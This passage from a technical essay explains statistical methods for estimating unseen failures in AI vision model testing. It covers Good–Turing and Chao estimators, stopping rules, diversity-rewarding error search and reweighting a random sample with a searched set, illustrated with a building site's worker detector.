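*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The paper gives the rule for n above 30, but the approximation is already close at 30. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate above 1% needs about 300 pictures without a failure. If the man under the pipe appears in 0.05% of frames, the firm would have to go through about 600,000 random frames to collect 300 of him.

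The trials also have to be independent, so 30 consecutive frames of one man won't do.

A few failures don't give a precise estimate of the rate either. If the detector misses the man in three of five independent pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Comparing two slices takes far more images, about 430 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

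### Estimating what nobody has found

The failures that testers have seen only once help to show how many kinds they haven't seen at all. Take a list of finds and imagine that any one of them was the last to arrive. It would have been new only if no other find on the list matched it, which makes it a singleton, a pattern found exactly once. The share of finds that are singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next find will be new:

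chance of something new ≈ singletons ÷ finds.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War (Chao and Colwell, 2017, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*). Ecologists use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a species not yet in their sample.

This estimate works well on the earlier invented pool with low light and 100 unusual scenes. After 2,000 random images, the tester had about 90 failures, and 33 of the unusual scenes had failed exactly once. The estimate is 33 ÷ 90, or 37%, which is also the true chance that the next failure involves a scene that hasn't failed yet.

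Anne Chao's estimator goes further and gives a minimum for the number of kinds still unseen. In a large random sample, it is roughly

singletons² ÷ (2 × doubletons),

where a doubleton is a pattern found exactly twice. The invented pool has about ten doubletons, so the estimate is 33² ÷ 20, or about 54 unseen scenes. The real number is 55. The 30 low-light failures play no part in this calculation, because a pattern that turns up 30 times says almost nothing about those that haven't turned up.

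*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software testing with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Each route that an input takes through the code counts as a species. In one run on an image-reading library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 routes had come up only once. At that point, about one input in 142,000 should have revealed a new route. After 24 hours, only 95 routes had come up just once and the figure was one in 1.3 million, so Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop.

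The estimate of how many routes existed was less accurate. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, and Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 and was finding hardly any more. The formula is meant to give a minimum, but its estimate was nearly a thousand too high, probably because the fuzzer changes its search as it learns. The formula assumes that each route's chance of coming up stays the same throughout the run, and Böhme warns that adaptive searches can bias the results, especially early on.

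Testers also adapt to what they find, which can make the estimates far too low. A tester who finds one snowy stop sign that the detector missed will usually look for more, so the pattern soon stops being a singleton, a failure seen only once. A list of AdaVision users' bugs, for example, would contain no singletons, because each bug needed at least eight failures. The Good–Turing estimate from that list would be zero, yet Gao and colleagues went on to find twelve more failing topics. A team using these methods should record each independent discovery separately from the follow-up searches it prompts.

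### Unseen causes in the Deblinder study

The ten developers who used Deblinder named eight suspected causes of the eyeglass detector's errors. Seven developers named the most common cause, and the counts for the rest were 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the 23 mentions were therefore of causes that only one developer named, so the estimated chance that the next mention is of a new cause is 3 ÷ 23, or 13%. The small-sample correction given by Chao and Colwell lowers this to 11%.

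For data from separate observers, Chao's estimate of the unseen causes can be worked out in three steps:

1. Three singletons from ten developers suggest that an eleventh would name 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 new causes on average.
2. The number of doubletons shows how easy the singletons are to find. With two doubletons, the estimated chance that a given developer names a particular singleton is (2 × 2) ÷ (9 × 3), or about 15%.
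3. Unseen causes are presumably no easier to name than singletons. If each has at most a 15% chance, it takes at least 0.3 ÷ 0.15, or about two, to produce 0.3 new causes per developer.

The estimated total is therefore at least ten causes. There could be many more if the unseen causes are harder to spot than the singletons. Even if they are equally easy to spot, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 8 to 25, by the method Chao and Colwell describe. Another of their formulas suggests that it would take more than 20 extra developers before every cause found had been named by at least two people.

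The result also depends on which hypotheses count as the same. Cabrera and colleagues merged similar ones, and three of the developers were unsure how specific to be. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". The table shows how much one such decision can change the result, assuming no developer named both causes involved.

| How the causes are grouped | Singletons | Doubletons | Chance that the next find is new | Minimum unseen causes |
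|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 | 2 | 13% | 2 |
| "Shadow over eyes" merged with "eyes occluded" | 2 | 2 | 9% | 1 |
| "Bad image quality" split into blurred and dark | 5 | 1 | 22% | 11 |

The study also fits poorly with the method's assumption that developers are independent observers, each with the same chance of naming a given cause. They shared one map and could name only two or three causes each, which makes minor causes look rarer than they are.

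The estimate covers only causes that similar developers might name from the same 163 reports. If none of those reports concerned a child's glasses, even a thousand developers would probably never mention them. Some of the named causes may also not be real, since the developers didn't validate them all. If the detector never confuses eyebrows with frames, one of the three singletons is a mistake, and the two "unseen causes" could be too. The figures of 13% and two are best read as a sign that the list is probably incomplete.

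### Deciding when to stop

The Good–Turing estimate fluctuates, so a team that recalculates it every day and stops when it looks low enough may stop on a day when it happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the team wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Before each test, an imaginary gambler bets that no new kind will appear, winning a little if right and losing more if wrong. The odds give the gambler no expected profit while the true chance is 10% or higher. If the gambler's money grows to 20 times the original stake, the team can stop testing, with at most a 5% risk of having stopped too early.

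Li and colleagues tested this on records of AI agents writing software, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The chance of meeting an unseen kind began at around 15% and fell slowly. When every label was checked, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%. When an automatic judge did most of the labelling, they needed reliable labels for only 896 sessions but had to run 8,943 to make up for the judge's mistakes.

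For the guarantee to hold for a vision model, the test images would have to be sampled at random from deployment, or from a pool that differs from deployment in a known way. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish minor failures from catastrophic ones, so a 1% chance of an unseen failure could mean mislabelled wheelbarrows or missed workers.

### Rewarding variety in a search

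A search that rewards each error equally tends to produce an evaluation set full of similar images. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, criticize the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues for this, because it keeps returning to groups where it has already found errors. They object that it rewards a near-duplicate as much as a new kind of error, and gives no reward for finding out how far a weakness extends. It also treats an error on a very unusual image the same as an error on an image that resembles many other inputs, which may also be at risk.

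Their alternative gives a set of errors S the score

U = Σ c(x) × [highest similarity between x and any error in S].

The sum is over every image x that the model has confidently put in the class under test, and c(x) is the model's confidence. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and drops quickly with distance. An error therefore "explains" the images near it, and a second error nearby adds little because the first has already explained most of the same images.

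Bansal and Weld tested their search on pictures of cats and dogs, using a classifier trained without black cats. The first five errors found by the older search were mostly tabby cats near a cage, while the first five found by their search were more varied. Across this dataset and three text datasets, their search scored 24% to 46% higher on average. It reached 48% to 74% of the score of a similar search that was given the location of every error in advance.

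The comparison favours their method because, as they acknowledge, it was designed to maximise the score used. They also measured how similar pictures were by comparing raw pixels. Two photographs of the same cat can differ greatly by that measure if one is brighter, so pictures with varied pixels don't necessarily reveal varied error patterns.

This score gives little weight to rare scenes. Suppose the building firm's model labels 1,000 dim frames and five frames of the man under the pipe "no worker", each with a confidence of 0.9. If an error in a dim frame has an average similarity of 0.5 to the other dim frames, finding it adds about 450 points. Finding an error in a frame of the man adds at most 4.5 points, even if its similarity to all five of his frames is 1. The search will move to his frames only when another dim error would add less than 4.5 points.

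The firm could give the man's frames more weight because missing him could be fatal. Pal and colleagues propose a similar adjustment to their blind-spot measure, which multiplies each condition's frequency by a number reflecting the harm it could cause. With a weight of 100, an error on the man would add up to 450 points, as much as the first error on a dim frame. But someone has to think of a scene before assigning it a weight.

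### Combining a random sample with a searched set

Suppose a detector gets 95% of common images right and 40% of rare ones. On an evaluation set with equal numbers of each, it scores 67.5%. If rare images make up only 0.5% of what it meets in use, its accuracy there is

0.995 × 95% + 0.005 × 40% = 94.7%.

This calculation, called reweighting, multiplies the accuracy on each slice by that slice's share of deployment and adds up the results. It can also be done image by image, with each image weighted by its slice's share of deployment divided by that slice's share of the evaluation set. Each common image has a weight of 0.995 ÷ 0.5 = 1.99 and each rare one 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01.

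The reweighted score estimates how often the detector will be right, but rare failures barely affect it. Raising accuracy on rare images from 40% to 90% would prevent five-sixths of those failures and add only a quarter of a point to the score. A team that cares about the man under the pipe should look at the 40% accuracy on rare images as well as the reweighted score of 94.7%.

A random sample and a searched set can supply different parts of the calculation:

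1. Draw a random sample of images from actual use, or something close to it, and label them all. This gives an overall score and an estimate of how common each condition is.
2. Search any useful pool for failures, and describe in words each slice on which the model seems weak.
3. Collect fresh images that fit each description, without looking at the model's answers, and measure the failure rate on them.
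4. Combine the failure rates from step 3 with the frequencies from step 1. For everything outside those slices, use the failure rate from the random sample.

An image of a man lying down in the dark may belong to two slices, so the team has to assign it to one or count the combination as a separate slice.

The frequency of a rare condition will be uncertain. If 10 of 2,000 random images show the condition, its true share could be anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.92%. Across that range, the reweighted accuracy falls only from 94.9% to 94.5%, but the expected number of rare failures grows almost fourfold. Reweighting also can't account for conditions missing from the evaluation set. Without night images, for example, there is no night score to multiply by night's share of deployment.

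Step 3 requires fresh images because a search finds slices that failed often by chance as well as real weaknesses. Suppose a tester examines 50 slices of 20 images each, and the model's true failure rate is 10% on every slice. By chance, about two slices will have five or more failures, an apparent failure rate of at least 25%. A tester who reports those two has found no real weakness, and the slices' failure rates on new images will probably be close to 10%.

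New images should also resemble those the model will process in use. A web search for "man lying under a pipe" may return clear, well-lit photographs from plumbing advertisements, and a detector could perform much better on these than on the firm's own footage. Once a team has used images to retrain the model, it needs different ones to test the result.

### Comparing models on one model's failures

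An evaluation set built from one model's errors is biased against that model. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of workers, and B misses half of the workers that A misses. If a tester builds a set from 100 of A's misses, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%, though they are equally good. A set built from B's misses would reverse the result.

A retrained version of A may likewise do better on A's old failures without being better overall, so the team should check whether it now misses workers that the old version found.

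Drawing fresh images for each description removes much of this bias, because the new images include some that A gets right. But the descriptions still come from A's weaknesses. If B is poor at detecting workers seen through glass and A isn't, nobody searching A's errors will write that description. A fair comparison requires searching both models with the same people, tools and time, then testing both on the slices from both searches.

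### What a report should state

A reader can't judge an evaluation from only a score and a list of weaknesses. The table shows the other details a report should include, with invented entries for the building firm.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 18,000 frames from six cameras on one site, March to May, 9% of them at night |
| Search effort | 20 hours and 6,200 frames viewed, using text search and a low-confidence filter |
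| Who searched | Two engineers who built the detector and two site supervisors |
| Finds per pattern | Low light 31, half-hidden worker 22, cluttered background 14, crouching 2, reflection in a puddle 1, man under a pipe 1 |
| Singletons | 2 of 71 finds |
| Slices too small to judge | Crouching (11 fresh images), lying down (4) |

The pool limits what the testers could find. Going by these entries, they could not have found failures involving snow, or perhaps any that happen only on other sites. How much a missing pattern means depends on the search effort, since one that nobody found in 20 hours could easily turn up in 200. Naming the tools also helps, because a filter that selects low-confidence predictions will miss confident errors.

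The searchers' backgrounds matter too. If only the supervisors found the man, a future team without one might miss him.

Finds should be separate events, counted before any follow-up search. Based on the two singletons (patterns found only once), the estimated chance that the next find is new is about 3%, provided that the testers keep searching the same pool in the same way. This chance applies to each find and doesn't measure how serious the next new pattern would be.

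If a slice is too small, the report should give counts without a percentage. For example, if the detector found three of the four people lying down, readers might compare "75% accurate" with its score on thousands of ordinary frames. They would more easily see that the firm needs more pictures if the report said the detector missed one of four.
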